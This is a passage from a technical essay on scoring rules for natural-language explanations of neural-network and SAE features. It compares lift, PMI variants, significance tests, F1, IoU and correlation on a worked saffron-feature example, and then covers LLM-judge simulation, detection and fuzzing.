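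Rare descriptions can score high by chance because their scores are divided by an expected count close to zero. Hahsler and Hornik give the example of two unrelated items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 baskets. The items are expected to share one basket, but the probability that they share two or more is 0.26, so a lift of 2 or higher is quite likely even without any association.

Both proposed replacements use the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of joint occurrences if the two items are unrelated and their totals stay fixed.

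- *Hyper-lift* divides the observed count by a high quantile of this distribution instead of its mean. With the 99% quantile, the divisor is the highest count one would expect to see 99% of the time.
- *Hyper-confidence* is the probability that chance alone would produce a smaller count than the observed one. It equals 1 minus the p-value of a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether two yes-or-no properties are related.

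For rules with a support of at least 0.1% and one item on the right-hand side, they counted how many each measure accepted.

| Condition for accepting a rule | Rules in real data | Rules in simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum support only | 40,943 | 8,685 |
| Lift above 1 | 40,011 | 5,812 |
| Lift above 2 | 27,334 | 180 |
| Hyper-lift above 1 | 30,083 | 196 |
| Hyper-lift above 2 | 1,563 | 0 |
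| Hyper-confidence above 0.9 | 36,724 | 1,531 |
| Hyper-confidence above 0.9999 | 15,046 | 1 |

The new measures improve modestly on lift. Hyper-lift above 1 kept about 10% more of the real rules than lift above 2, with roughly the same number of false ones. The new measures were clearly better only where a user could tolerate very few false rules. The comparison also favors them, because the simulated baskets follow the independence model that both measures assume. In a more persuasive experiment, Hahsler and Hornik generated 100 artificial data sets with known patterns planted in them, and hyper-confidence beat lift by a wider margin.

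### The remedies applied to the saffron feature

The table shows each remedy's scores for the four explanations. The minimum support is 100 contexts. The last row shows the p-value from Fisher's test, and a lower value is stronger evidence of an association.

| | BROAD | RIGHT | NARROW | LUCKY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | 818 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lift with minimum support | 10 | 818 | removed | removed |
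| Normalised PMI | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weighted PMI, λ = 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.81 | −3.32 | −5.98 |
| Weighted PMI, λ = 0.6 | 1.99 | 5.74 | 3.32 | 1.99 |
| Standardised lift | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Laplace-corrected precision | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Lift with 0.5 added to both counts | 10 | 563 | 21 | 3 |
| Hyper-lift, 99% quantile | about 8 | 225 | undefined | undefined |
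| p-value | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 |

A **minimum support** of 100 contexts in which the feature fires and the text fits removes NARROW and LUCKY, leaving RIGHT with the highest lift. This is the simplest remedy, but narrow explanations that pass the threshold can still win. For example, a fifth explanation, "saffron in a recipe", fits 500 contexts, and the feature fires in all of them. Its lift of 1,000 beats RIGHT, even though it misses half the contexts in which the feature fires. The top grocery rules similarly sat right above the cut-off.

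A fixed threshold also brings back the rare item problem, because a feature that fires in only 80 contexts could never have an acceptable explanation. Liu and colleagues let the threshold vary with the item. In their experiments, they set it to a chosen fraction of the item's frequency, subject to a fixed lower limit. Setting the threshold as a fraction of a feature's frequency amounts to requiring a minimum recall. That is fairer to rare features, but someone still has to choose the fraction, and explanations that barely meet the threshold will still tend to have the highest lift.

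Williams describes Bouma's **normalised PMI**, which divides PMI by −log P(fires and fits). The result is 1 when firing and fit occur only together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they never coincide. The divisor grows as the joint event gets rarer, from 10.1 bits for RIGHT to 16.6 for NARROW, which is enough to rank RIGHT first.

Normalised PMI keeps some of the bias towards rare descriptions. BROAD has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, while NARROW has a recall of 0.01 and a precision of 1. A measure that penalised low precision and low recall equally would give them the same score, but normalised PMI gives BROAD 0.33 and NARROW 0.60. Even LUCKY scores higher than BROAD, at 0.50. The measure still seems safe for choosing among explanations that are all fairly good, because it penalises the two errors about equally when they are small.

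A cruder correction multiplies PMI by the joint probability. This greatly lowers NARROW's score but can favor descriptions that are too broad. If "saffron or turmeric" fits 2,300 contexts, including all 1,000 firing ones, it narrowly beats RIGHT on this measure even though its precision is only 0.43.

**Weighted PMI.** The constant λ scales the credit that an explanation gets for being rare. An appendix to *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models* (2022), a paper on ranking the steps that a language model proposes for a task, rewrites the formula in a way that makes the role of λ much clearer. In the terms used here, and leaving out a part that is the same for every explanation of a feature, it becomes:

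weighted PMI = (1 − λ) × log(recall) + λ × log(precision)

Setting λ to 0 ranks explanations by recall, setting it to 1 ranks them by precision, and values in between mix the two. At 0.5 the ranking depends on recall multiplied by precision, and BROAD and NARROW tie.

RIGHT beats BROAD when λ is above about 0.02 and beats NARROW when it is below about 0.96. The range is this wide because BROAD and NARROW are such poor descriptions. Against the closer rivals "saffron or turmeric" and "saffron in a recipe", RIGHT wins only for λ between about 0.14 and 0.75. MILAN's λ of 0.2 and the 0.6 used in the basic version of CLIP-Dissect both fall within this narrower range, but those methods estimate their probabilities differently, so the agreement doesn't prove much. SoftWPMI, the default version of CLIP-Dissect, uses a λ of 1 and still does well, probably because Oikarinen and Weng choose labels from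 a fixed list of common words, which excludes descriptions like "saffron in a paella recipe".

Weighted PMI did not pass the checks that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on scoring rules. One check randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and a reliable rule should then give it a lower score. Weighted PMI scored 96% on this check but only 59% on the companion check, which makes the concept too broad. The rewritten formula suggests a reason. Halving the text that fits lowers the score by 1 − λ bits if precision stays the same, while doubling it without adding any firing contexts lowers the score by λ bits. When λ is small, so is the second penalty, and errors in the estimated probabilities can easily hide it.

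**Standardised lift.** In *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013) rescale each rule's lift relative to the maximum it could reach. They compare two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. The maximum is 2 for the first rule and 10 for the second, so their rescaled scores are 0.975 and 0.195.

The argument is reasonable for judging a single rule, but it does not help in choosing between explanations. Dividing lift by its ceiling leaves the joint count divided by the smaller of the two totals, which is the larger of precision and recall. The full formula also subtracts a lower limit, which changes little here. BROAD and NARROW are each perfect on one of these measures, so they score above RIGHT, which is slightly imperfect on both. For LUCKY, the upper and lower limits in the version that Hahsler lists are equal, so the formula divides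 zero by zero.

Another approach is to smooth the counts so that small samples carry less weight. Laplace-corrected confidence, also on Hahsler's list, adds 1 to the number of successes and usually 2 to the number of trials. Applied to precision, this turns LUCKY's 1/1 into 2/3 and NARROW's 10/10 into 11/12, so LUCKY falls below RIGHT but NARROW stays ahead. The correction pulls every explanation's precision towards one half, which is far too high for a feature that fires in one context in 1,000. An explanation that fitted no text at all would score 0.5, fifty times BROAD's score.

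Pulling lift towards 1, the value for unrelated events, makes more sense. Williams describes a method of this kind that DuMouchel developed for finding side effects in reports about medicines, where lift is called the "relative reporting ratio". The method assumes that most drug-reaction pairs are unrelated and a few are strongly related, and it shrinks each estimate accordingly, moving those based on the smallest counts most. A simplified version adds the same constant to the observed and expected counts. With a constant of 0.5, LUCKY's lift falls from 1,000 to 3 and NARROW's from 1,000 to 21, while RIGHT's is still 563.

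Smoothing works against NARROW only because NARROW fits just 10 contexts. If the test used a billion contexts, with everything in the same proportions, NARROW would fit 10,000 and keep a lift of 952 after smoothing, against 818 for RIGHT. Smoothing corrects for a lack of evidence. More text supplies that evidence, but it doesn't make NARROW a better explanation, because NARROW still covers no larger a share of the firing.

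**Significance tests.** Hyper-lift and hyper-confidence have a similar limit. By chance, NARROW would share an average of 0.01 contexts with the feature. The 99% quantile of this chance distribution is 0, so hyper-lift divides 10 by 0. If NARROW fitted 11 contexts instead, all of them firing, the quantile would be 1 and hyper-lift would be 11. This jump between 10 and 11 contexts makes hyper-lift a poor guide for very specific explanations.

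Fisher's test gives NARROW a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰, so it passes at any threshold a researcher might set. This result is correct, because the test measures only whether firing and fit are related at all, and paella recipes with saffron do make the feature fire. But the p-value does not show that NARROW leaves out 990 firing contexts.

Ranking by hyper-confidence doesn't help, because the values for BROAD, RIGHT and NARROW all round to exactly 1 in ordinary computer precision. Ranking by the p-values themselves, calculated as logarithms, does put RIGHT first, but p-values depend heavily on how much text the test used and are a poor measure of how good an explanation is. Research on word associations gives another reason for caution. Damani and Ghonge (2013) found that two measures that build statistical significance into PMI did worse than plain PMI on some tasks. They thought the idea was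 sound but had been applied slightly incorrectly, and their corrected versions did better than PMI.

### Trying many explanations

Significance tests are most useful against explanations like LUCKY, particularly when there are many candidates. Suppose a researcher tries 10,000 descriptions that have nothing to do with the saffron feature, and each fits exactly one context. The feature fires in one context in 1,000, so about 10 of the descriptions will fit a context where it fires, just by chance. Each of those 10 will have a lift of 1,000, which is higher than RIGHT's. Searches of this size are common. CLIP-Dissect, for example, compares each neuron with 20,000 words.

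An uncorrected test does not remove these rare descriptions, because each has a p-value of 0.001, which is below the usual threshold of 0.01. Hahsler and Hornik saw the same effect in the grocery data, where 3,732 of 19,272 tests passed at 0.01. Chance alone would account for about 193 of those, or 5.2% of the accepted rules, although each test had only a 1% risk of error.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. It left 652 rules in the real grocery data and none in the simulated data. For 10,000 candidate explanations, the threshold drops from 0.01 to one in a million, and all 10 that passed by chance now fail. An explanation that fits two contexts, both firing, has a p-value just under one in a million and barely passes, but only 0.01 such accidents are expected among 10,000 candidates. The correction will also reject some true explanations that are very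 rare.

The correction can be too weak for two reasons. First, the test treats contexts as independent, but contexts of a few dozen tokens often come from the same document. If all ten of NARROW's contexts came from one long recipe page, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so counting documents would be safer. Second, the number of candidates can be larger than it looks. A language model that writes one explanation after reading 40 firing examples has in effect chosen it over many others that fit the examples less well, and nobody can say how many to correct for.

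Testing on fresh text avoids the second difficulty, because an explanation fixed in advance gets only one try. If LUCKY fits one context in a new sample, the chance that the feature fires there is again 1 in 1,000. But NARROW would do as well on the new sample as on the old one, so ranking it below RIGHT requires a score that also counts the firing contexts an explanation misses.

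## Choosing a rule that penalises both errors

BROAD scores higher on recall and NARROW scores higher on lift because, for a given feature, each measure depends on only one of the two kinds of error, counted in cells *b* and *c*. Several standard measures use both counts and differ mainly in how they treat contexts where the feature doesn't fire and the text doesn't fit the explanation.

### Six measures that use both counts

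The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so BROAD's perfect recall can't make up for its precision of 0.01.

*Intersection over union* (IoU), or the Jaccard index, takes the contexts where the feature fires and the text fits, and divides them by the contexts where at least one of these is true:

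IoU = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always put a pair of explanations in the same order. The choice between them can still change which method has the higher average score, although Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter which one a researcher uses. Suppose one method's explanations of two features both have an IoU of 0.5, and another method's have IoUs of 1.0 and 0.05. The second method has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower average F1 (0.55 against 0.67).

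For yes-or-no lists, *cosine similarity* is the geometric mean of precision and recall:

cosine = √(precision × recall) = *a* / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*))

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For yes-or-no lists it is leverage divided by a term for how much each list varies. With *p* for the feature's base rate and *q* for the explanation's:

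correlation = leverage / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

BROAD narrowly beat RIGHT on leverage, but it fits so much more text that its divisor is about nine times as large.

The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is meant for judges that rate how well each context fits the explanation instead of answering yes or no. The calculation starts with a strict cut-off that counts only the highest-rated contexts as fitting, then loosens it one step at a time. Each step adds the precision at that cut-off times the gain in recall to the total. With yes-or-no verdicts and a rare feature, the total is almost exactly precision times recall.

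*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about firing once we know whether the text fits the explanation. If a feature fires with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0.0114 for the saffron feature. The feature never fires outside food text, so no uncertainty remains there. It fires 1% of the time in the tenth of contexts that are about food, which leaves 0.081 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.081, or 0.0081 bits, so BROAD removes about 29% of the original uncertainty.

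The table adds the two closer rival explanations from the discussion of weighted PMI. "Saffron or turmeric" fits 2,300 contexts, including all 1,000 in which the feature fires. "Saffron in a recipe" fits 500 contexts, and the feature fires in all of them.

| | BROAD | RIGHT | NARROW | Saffron or turmeric | Saffron in a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
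| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty removed | 29% | 80% | 1% | 80% | 46% |

RIGHT comes first on every row, but its mutual information is only slightly higher than that of "saffron or turmeric" (80.5% against 80.1%). An explanation that covered all the firing contexts and 1,200 others would score higher than RIGHT, despite a precision of just 0.45. Mutual information favours broad explanations of rare features because a firing context outside the explanation is very surprising and adds many bits of uncertainty, while a wrongly included context adds only about one. It also has no sign, so "Text that does not mention saffron" removes exactly as much uncertainty as RIGHT, although its correlation with the feature is −0.86. These are good reasons to prefer one of the other five.

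A formula can use all four cells and still fail to penalise each error. The odds ratio, *ad* / *bc*, is infinite for both BROAD and NARROW because each has a zero in one of its error cells, so it ranks RIGHT last. Yule's Q, which Shaikh and colleagues study, rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1. It gives BROAD and NARROW 1 and RIGHT 0.99996.

The choice of average matters too. The ordinary average of precision and recall gives BROAD and NARROW 0.505 each, which is far too generous. *All-confidence*, on Hahsler's list, is at the other extreme: it takes the smaller of the two and gives RIGHT 0.82. F1 and cosine lie between these, and F1 is the stricter of the pair.

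IoU has also been used to choose explanations, not just score them. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for the combination of labelled concepts with the highest IoU for each neuron, starting with single labels and extending them with OR, AND and NOT. Adding an OR can broaden an explanation that is too narrow, and adding an AND NOT can narrow one that is too broad. For one neuron in an image network, the search started with "bullring", which had an IoU of 0.05. The final formula listed eight kinds of sports ground, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, still far below RIGHT's 0.75.

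### Adding text in which nothing happens

Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2002) compared 21 measures for association rules and found that they often conflict, and that each has properties that suit some fields and not others. In the textbook chapter *Association Analysis*, one of the ten example tables ranks first by lift and last by correlation. That table has 61 cases with both items, 2,483 with only the first and 4 with only the second, so it has much the same shape as NARROW.

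One property that Tan and his co-authors examined is *null-invariance*. A measure is null-invariant if its value stays the same when someone adds cases that contain neither item. In the textbook's example, the link between the words "data" and "mining" in a collection of documents shouldn't change when someone adds many articles about ice fishing.

Suppose the saffron test gains 9,000,000 contexts about ice fishing, none of which mention food or make the feature fire. Only cell *d* changes.

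| | BROAD, before | BROAD, after | RIGHT, before | RIGHT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | 100 | 818 | 8,182 |
| Uncertainty removed | 29% | 45% | 80% | 83% |
| Correlation | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Lift rises tenfold for every explanation of the feature, although none has become better or worse. Their order stays the same, so the change doesn't affect a choice between explanations on one body of text. It does make published scores hard to compare, because the difference between a lift of 8,000 in one study and 800 in another may reflect only how much irrelevant text each study used. F1, IoU and cosine avoid this problem because *d* doesn't appear in their formulas.

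Correlation does use *d*, yet it barely moves. The reason is easiest to see in the version of the formula with counts:

correlation = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

When *d* is far larger than the other cells, *c* + *d* and *b* + *d* are both close to *d*, so the denominator is close to *d* × √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)). In the numerator, *bc* is tiny compared with *ad*. Cancelling *d* leaves *a* / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)), the square root of precision times recall. Crall (2023) proves that this is the exact limit as *d* goes to infinity in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is another name for the correlation of two yes-or-no lists. For a feature as rare as the saffron one, correlation and cosine agree to two decimal places for any reasonably specific explanation.

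Correlation is therefore not strictly null-invariant, but it behaves almost as if it were. Sudarsanam, Kumar and Ravindran, in *Rate of Change Analysis for Interestingness Measures*, argue that the existing properties miss some of the ways measures behave. They instead examine how much a measure changes when one cell gains a single case. Under this analysis, each extra empty context raises lift by the same amount however many there are already, while its effect on correlation shrinks towards zero.

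### The case against requiring null-invariance

A null-invariant measure can't show whether an explanation beats chance. Shaikh and colleagues point out that cosine, unlike lift, has no fixed value for two unrelated events. If their base rates are *p* and *q*, their cosine is √(*pq*).

No null-invariant score avoids this problem, because it depends only on *a*, *b* and *c*, while whether firing and fit are related also depends on *d*. They are unrelated when *ad* = *bc*. For RIGHT, with 900, 200 and 100 in the first three cells, *d* would have to be about 22. In a test with only 22 contexts outside those three cells, the feature would fire in 82% of all contexts and in 82% of the contexts that mention saffron. The explanation would not help predict when the feature fires, but its F1 would still be 0.86.

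That test is artificial, but some features do fire on a large share of text. The explanation "text in English" from the earlier example fits 90% of all contexts but only 80% of those in which the feature fires. If the feature fires in half of all contexts, the explanation has an F1 of 0.57, even though its lift is 0.89 and its correlation is −0.33.

Mu and Andreas seem to have run into something similar in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For one neuron, the best formula required a noun in the first sentence and excluded the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Almost any pair of sentences fits this formula, and they marked the neuron as "unclear". Its IoU was 0.59, against 0.12 to 0.24 for three other neurons whose formulas they could interpret. The score is most likely high because the neuron fires on more than half of all pairs, so nearly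 any very common description would score well.

Correlation deals with the problem by subtracting the chance value. Its formula can be rearranged as:

correlation = (cosine − √(*pq*)) / √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

For RIGHT, the subtracted term is only 0.001. Most SAE features are at least as rare as the saffron feature, and for those the objection matters little in practice, because an explanation unrelated to the saffron feature would have an expected F1 of at most 0.002. For a feature that fires half the time, that maximum is 0.67. Correlation is therefore much better for common features, though F1 is safe for rare ones.

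*Association Analysis* argues against using correlation for data such as words in documents, where presence means more than absence. Correlation gives shared absence the same weight as shared presence, so it stays the same if every yes in both lists becomes a no and every no a yes. In the chapter's example, 880 of 1,000 cases have both items, 50 have only the first, 50 have only the second and 20 have neither. Swapping yes and no lowers the cosine from about 0.95 to 0.29, while the correlation stays at 0.23. But chance alone would give a cosine of 0.93 before the swap, so 0.95 is only slightly above chance, and the low correlation seems less misleading.

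### Deleting and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring rules more systematically. Their framework, NeuronEval, splits any evaluation of an explanation into four parts: the body of text or images, the unit that counts as one case, the source of the labels marking which cases fit the explanation, and the scoring formula. This let them hold the first three fixed and compare 18 formulas.

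The source of the labels can restrict the choice of formula. Some studies have a model generate inputs from the explanation and label all other inputs as not fitting, although some of those do fit. Because this leaves some labels missing, these studies mostly use formulas that missing labels hardly affect, and those formulas favour narrow explanations. Oikarinen and his co-authors suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit.

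The two tests of the formulas work as follows:

1. Take a neuron and the concept that describes it correctly, with a label on every input that fits the concept.
2. For the missing-labels test, delete each label with a probability of one half. The concept is now too narrow.
3. For the extra-labels test, add labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many. The concept is now too broad.
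4. Recalculate the score, on a scale where the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, and check whether it has dropped by more than 0.001.

A rule passes if the score drops for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers ran the tests in eight settings. Four used layers of image classifiers, two used units and probes trained to recognise attributes of birds such as wing colour, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, at base rates from about one half down to 1 in 10,000.

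The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a firing input gets a higher rating than a non-firing one, with ties counting as half.

| | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
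| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Weighted PMI | 96% | 59% | unclear |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

Precision scores 46% on missing labels because deleting labels at random doesn't change it on average, and it rises for about as many neurons as it falls. The average for weighted PMI combines very different results across settings. In the extra-labels test, its score dropped for nearly every neuron in three of the image settings and for none in the two GPT-2 settings. Oikarinen and his co-authors also blame small values of λ, and they advise against the measure because a good λ is hard to choose without knowing the right answers.

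Correlation passes only on a fair sample of inputs. Its extra-labels result fell to 60% with *top-and-random sampling*, which takes half the inputs from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

Lift was not among the 18 rules, but its results follow from the formula. For a single feature, lift is precision divided by the feature's base rate, which the tests don't change. Deleting half the labels at random halves both the recall and the explanation's base rate, so lift stays the same and fails the missing-labels test. Doubling the labels of a perfect explanation cuts its precision from 1 to 0.5. This halves lift, from 1,000 to 500 for a feature like the saffron one, so lift passes the extra-labels test. Both results are expected, since lift ranks NARROW first.

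### Why rare features cause most of the failures

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC pass the simulated tests when the feature fires in at least 1% of cases. They fail when it fires less often, because they measure some or all of the errors against the large number of cases where the feature doesn't fire.

A perfect explanation of the saffron feature fits its 1,000 firing contexts and no others. The extra-labels test adds 1,000 wrong contexts. Half of the contexts that fit are now wrong, so precision and IoU fall from 1 to 0.5 and F1 falls to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing contexts judged correctly and the share of non-firing contexts judged correctly. It falls by only 0.0005, because the 1,000 errors are a small fraction of the 999,000 non-firing contexts. Accuracy has a different weakness at this base rate, since an explanation that fits no text is right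 99.9% of the time.

The pattern is the same for real neurons. Balanced accuracy passed both tests for all the bird attributes, which are fairly common (each appears in at least 5% of the images). For the GPT-2 neurons, adding labels lowered balanced accuracy in only about 10% of cases. SAE features are rarer than most of the GPT-2 tokens, so the GPT-2 results are probably the better guide to how balanced accuracy would do on SAE features.

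The cut-off of 0.001 affects whether balanced accuracy passes the extra-labels test. Doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by about half the base rate. For a class that makes up 1 in 1,000 images, the score falls by 0.0005, which fails the test. For one that makes up 1 in 365, it falls by 0.0014, which passes. This matches the results for two image collections with 1,000 and 365 classes, where 0% and 99% of single-class neurons passed, respectively. Balanced accuracy would have passed on both with a cut-off of 0.0001, but the same problem would remain for rarer features. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half at every base rate, so they pass at any sensible cut-off.

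The 90% requirement applies to averages, and F1's average of 94% hides how much it depends on a sensible firing threshold. In the final layer of a network that classifies places, deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons. The threshold is the likely cause. Oikarinen and his co-authors count a fixed top fraction of values as firing, and here that fraction seems to have been so small that only a few images per neuron counted. Most of the images labelled with a class then looked like errors, so deleting half of those labels removed about as much error as evidence.

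Random labels may also differ from real mistakes. Someone who labels a dog neuron "animals" wrongly includes cats and horses, not a random set of images. To check, the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet using WordNet, a database that arranges words into broader and narrower categories. They replaced each concept with its smallest broader category or its largest narrower one. All five rules that had passed before passed again, with scores of at least 91%. Balanced accuracy improved from 0% to 65% on overly broad concepts, perhaps because a real category often has more than twice as many images as one of its members. Neither version of the tests covers an explanation that is both too broad and too narrow.

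The results for two of the layers are also somewhat circular. Nobody knows the correct concepts for hidden neurons, so the researchers used whichever label had the highest IoU. Any change to that label was likely to lower IoU and F1, so the near-perfect results for these metrics on those layers are less impressive.

### Neurons with known meanings

Oikarinen and his co-authors stress that passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. In their second study, they tested how well each rule picks out correct explanations. They took neurons whose meaning is known, mostly output neurons, and scored every neuron against every candidate concept. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They graded the rules themselves by AUPRC, which is 1 when every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one. They used a random 5% of the neurons to tune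 settings such as the firing threshold.

The average covers ten settings. The other column shows one of them, which used correct labels and added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| | ImageNet with broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Weighted PMI | 0.76 | 0.80 |
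| Precision | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On average F1 beats precision by only 0.01, which is surprisingly little given that F1 penalises both errors. One reason is that most settings used separate classes as candidates, and these are easy to tell apart, as with a neuron for one breed of dog and a neuron for teapots. With correct labels and the 1,000 ImageNet classes alone, every rule in the table scored above 0.99. Adding the 400 broader categories reduced the score for the recall rule to 0.08, because a neuron for one breed now had perfect or nearly perfect recall for several categories that contain that breed. The setting with broader categories is more relevant to language model features, because their explanations are free text and can be as broad or narrow as the writer chooses.

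Lift would have matched precision in this study as well. When a fixed top fraction of values counts as firing, every neuron has the same base rate, so dividing precision by it doesn't change the rankings. If the threshold were zero, base rates would vary between features, and lift would probably do worse than precision because the rarest features would get the highest scores.

Correlation came first or second in nine of the ten settings. Its lead over F1 probably comes more from using graded firing values than from its formula, because no single threshold suits every neuron. SAE features have a natural threshold at zero, so they may benefit less from graded values. Output neurons may differ from hidden ones in other ways, and the researchers warn against relying too heavily on this ranking.

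Cosine came close behind, but with graded values its result depends on the neuron's average value, a flaw that doesn't show up with yes-or-no lists. When the researchers added 1 to every value of the bird neurons, cosine's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other rule's result changed. The shift makes every neuron look active all the time, so cosine matches it to whatever concept is most common. Correlation is the same calculation with each list's average subtracted first. The problem is smaller for SAE features, which are zero on most text and have averages near zero, but there is little reason to risk using cosine when correlation needs the same data.

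## Running the score with a language model as judge: simulation, detection and fuzzing

F1, correlation and the other measures that penalise both errors require a verdict on every context. For the saffron feature that means a million verdicts per explanation, and an SAE can have millions of features. Researchers therefore use a language model as the judge and give it only a small set of contexts per feature, from fewer than ten to a few hundred. They choose a set with plenty of firing contexts, which can change the ranking of explanations more than the choice of formula does.

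### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 study, which later papers usually cite as Bills et al., introduced *simulation*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record the neuron's value on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the sample at 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest values and ask for a short explanation.
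3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without the neuron's values, and have it predict the value on each token.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real values, over all the tokens in the new excerpts together.

With *a* for the real values, *s* for the predicted ones and bars for their averages, the simulation score is:

score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

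Doubling every prediction, or adding 1 to each, leaves this score unchanged, so the judge only has to get the relative values right. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's rescaling of the predictions therefore doesn't affect the score, provided that it keeps their order.

OpenAI also had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the gold standard. *Ablation scoring* replaces the neuron's real values with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

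ablation score = 1 − (average change using predicted values) / (average change using the neuron's mean value)

The score is 1 if the replacement changes nothing and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

The new excerpts in step 3 are chosen by *top-and-random sampling*. Huang and colleagues describe the usual set as ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest values and five drawn at random. Most neurons score low even with the help of this sampling. Chen found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's data.

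Simulation is slow because the judge has to predict a value for every token. A faster version gets all the predictions from one pass through the judge, but it needs the judge's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide. For this reason, Lee and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as their simulator.

### Detection and fuzzing

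EleutherAI, a research group, proposed two tests that need less compute in a 2024 blog post, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further. Both tests treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate contexts where the feature fires from contexts where it doesn't.

*Detection* works as follows:

1. Take 100 contexts in which the feature fires and 100 random ones in which it doesn't. The firing contexts include ten from each tenth of the feature's firing values, from weakest to strongest.
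2. Shuffle them and show the judge five at a time, along with the explanation.
3. Ask the judge to answer 1 for each context that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't.
4. Calculate the balanced accuracy of the answers, which gives the firing and non-firing contexts equal weight.

The worked examples in the prompt can influence how strictly the judge reads an explanation. One example uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answers mark a sentence about tackles and guards as a match but a sentence about a defensive end as a non-match, so the judge gets mixed guidance on whether a near match counts.

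*Fuzzing* uses the same format but puts markers around some tokens in each context, and the judge says whether every marked token fits the explanation. In a correct item, the marked tokens are those on which the feature fires. EleutherAI's first version used 70 firing contexts and made 20 of them incorrect by marking the wrong tokens, which the judge mostly failed to detect. In the later version that Chen describes, the incorrect items are contexts in which the feature doesn't fire at all.

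Detection and fuzzing catch different faults. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was explained as verbs connecting a subject to further details, often in formal writing. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs occur in nearly all text and the judge could not identify which contexts the explanation referred to.

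By contrast, an explanation of a feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of an address make the feature fire.

Fuzzing is probably even easier than detection for BROAD, "text about food". The marked token in a firing context is "saffron", which is about food. A random context about food would count against BROAD in detection, but in fuzzing the markers could fall on "the" and "Tuesday", and the judge would correctly reject those tokens.

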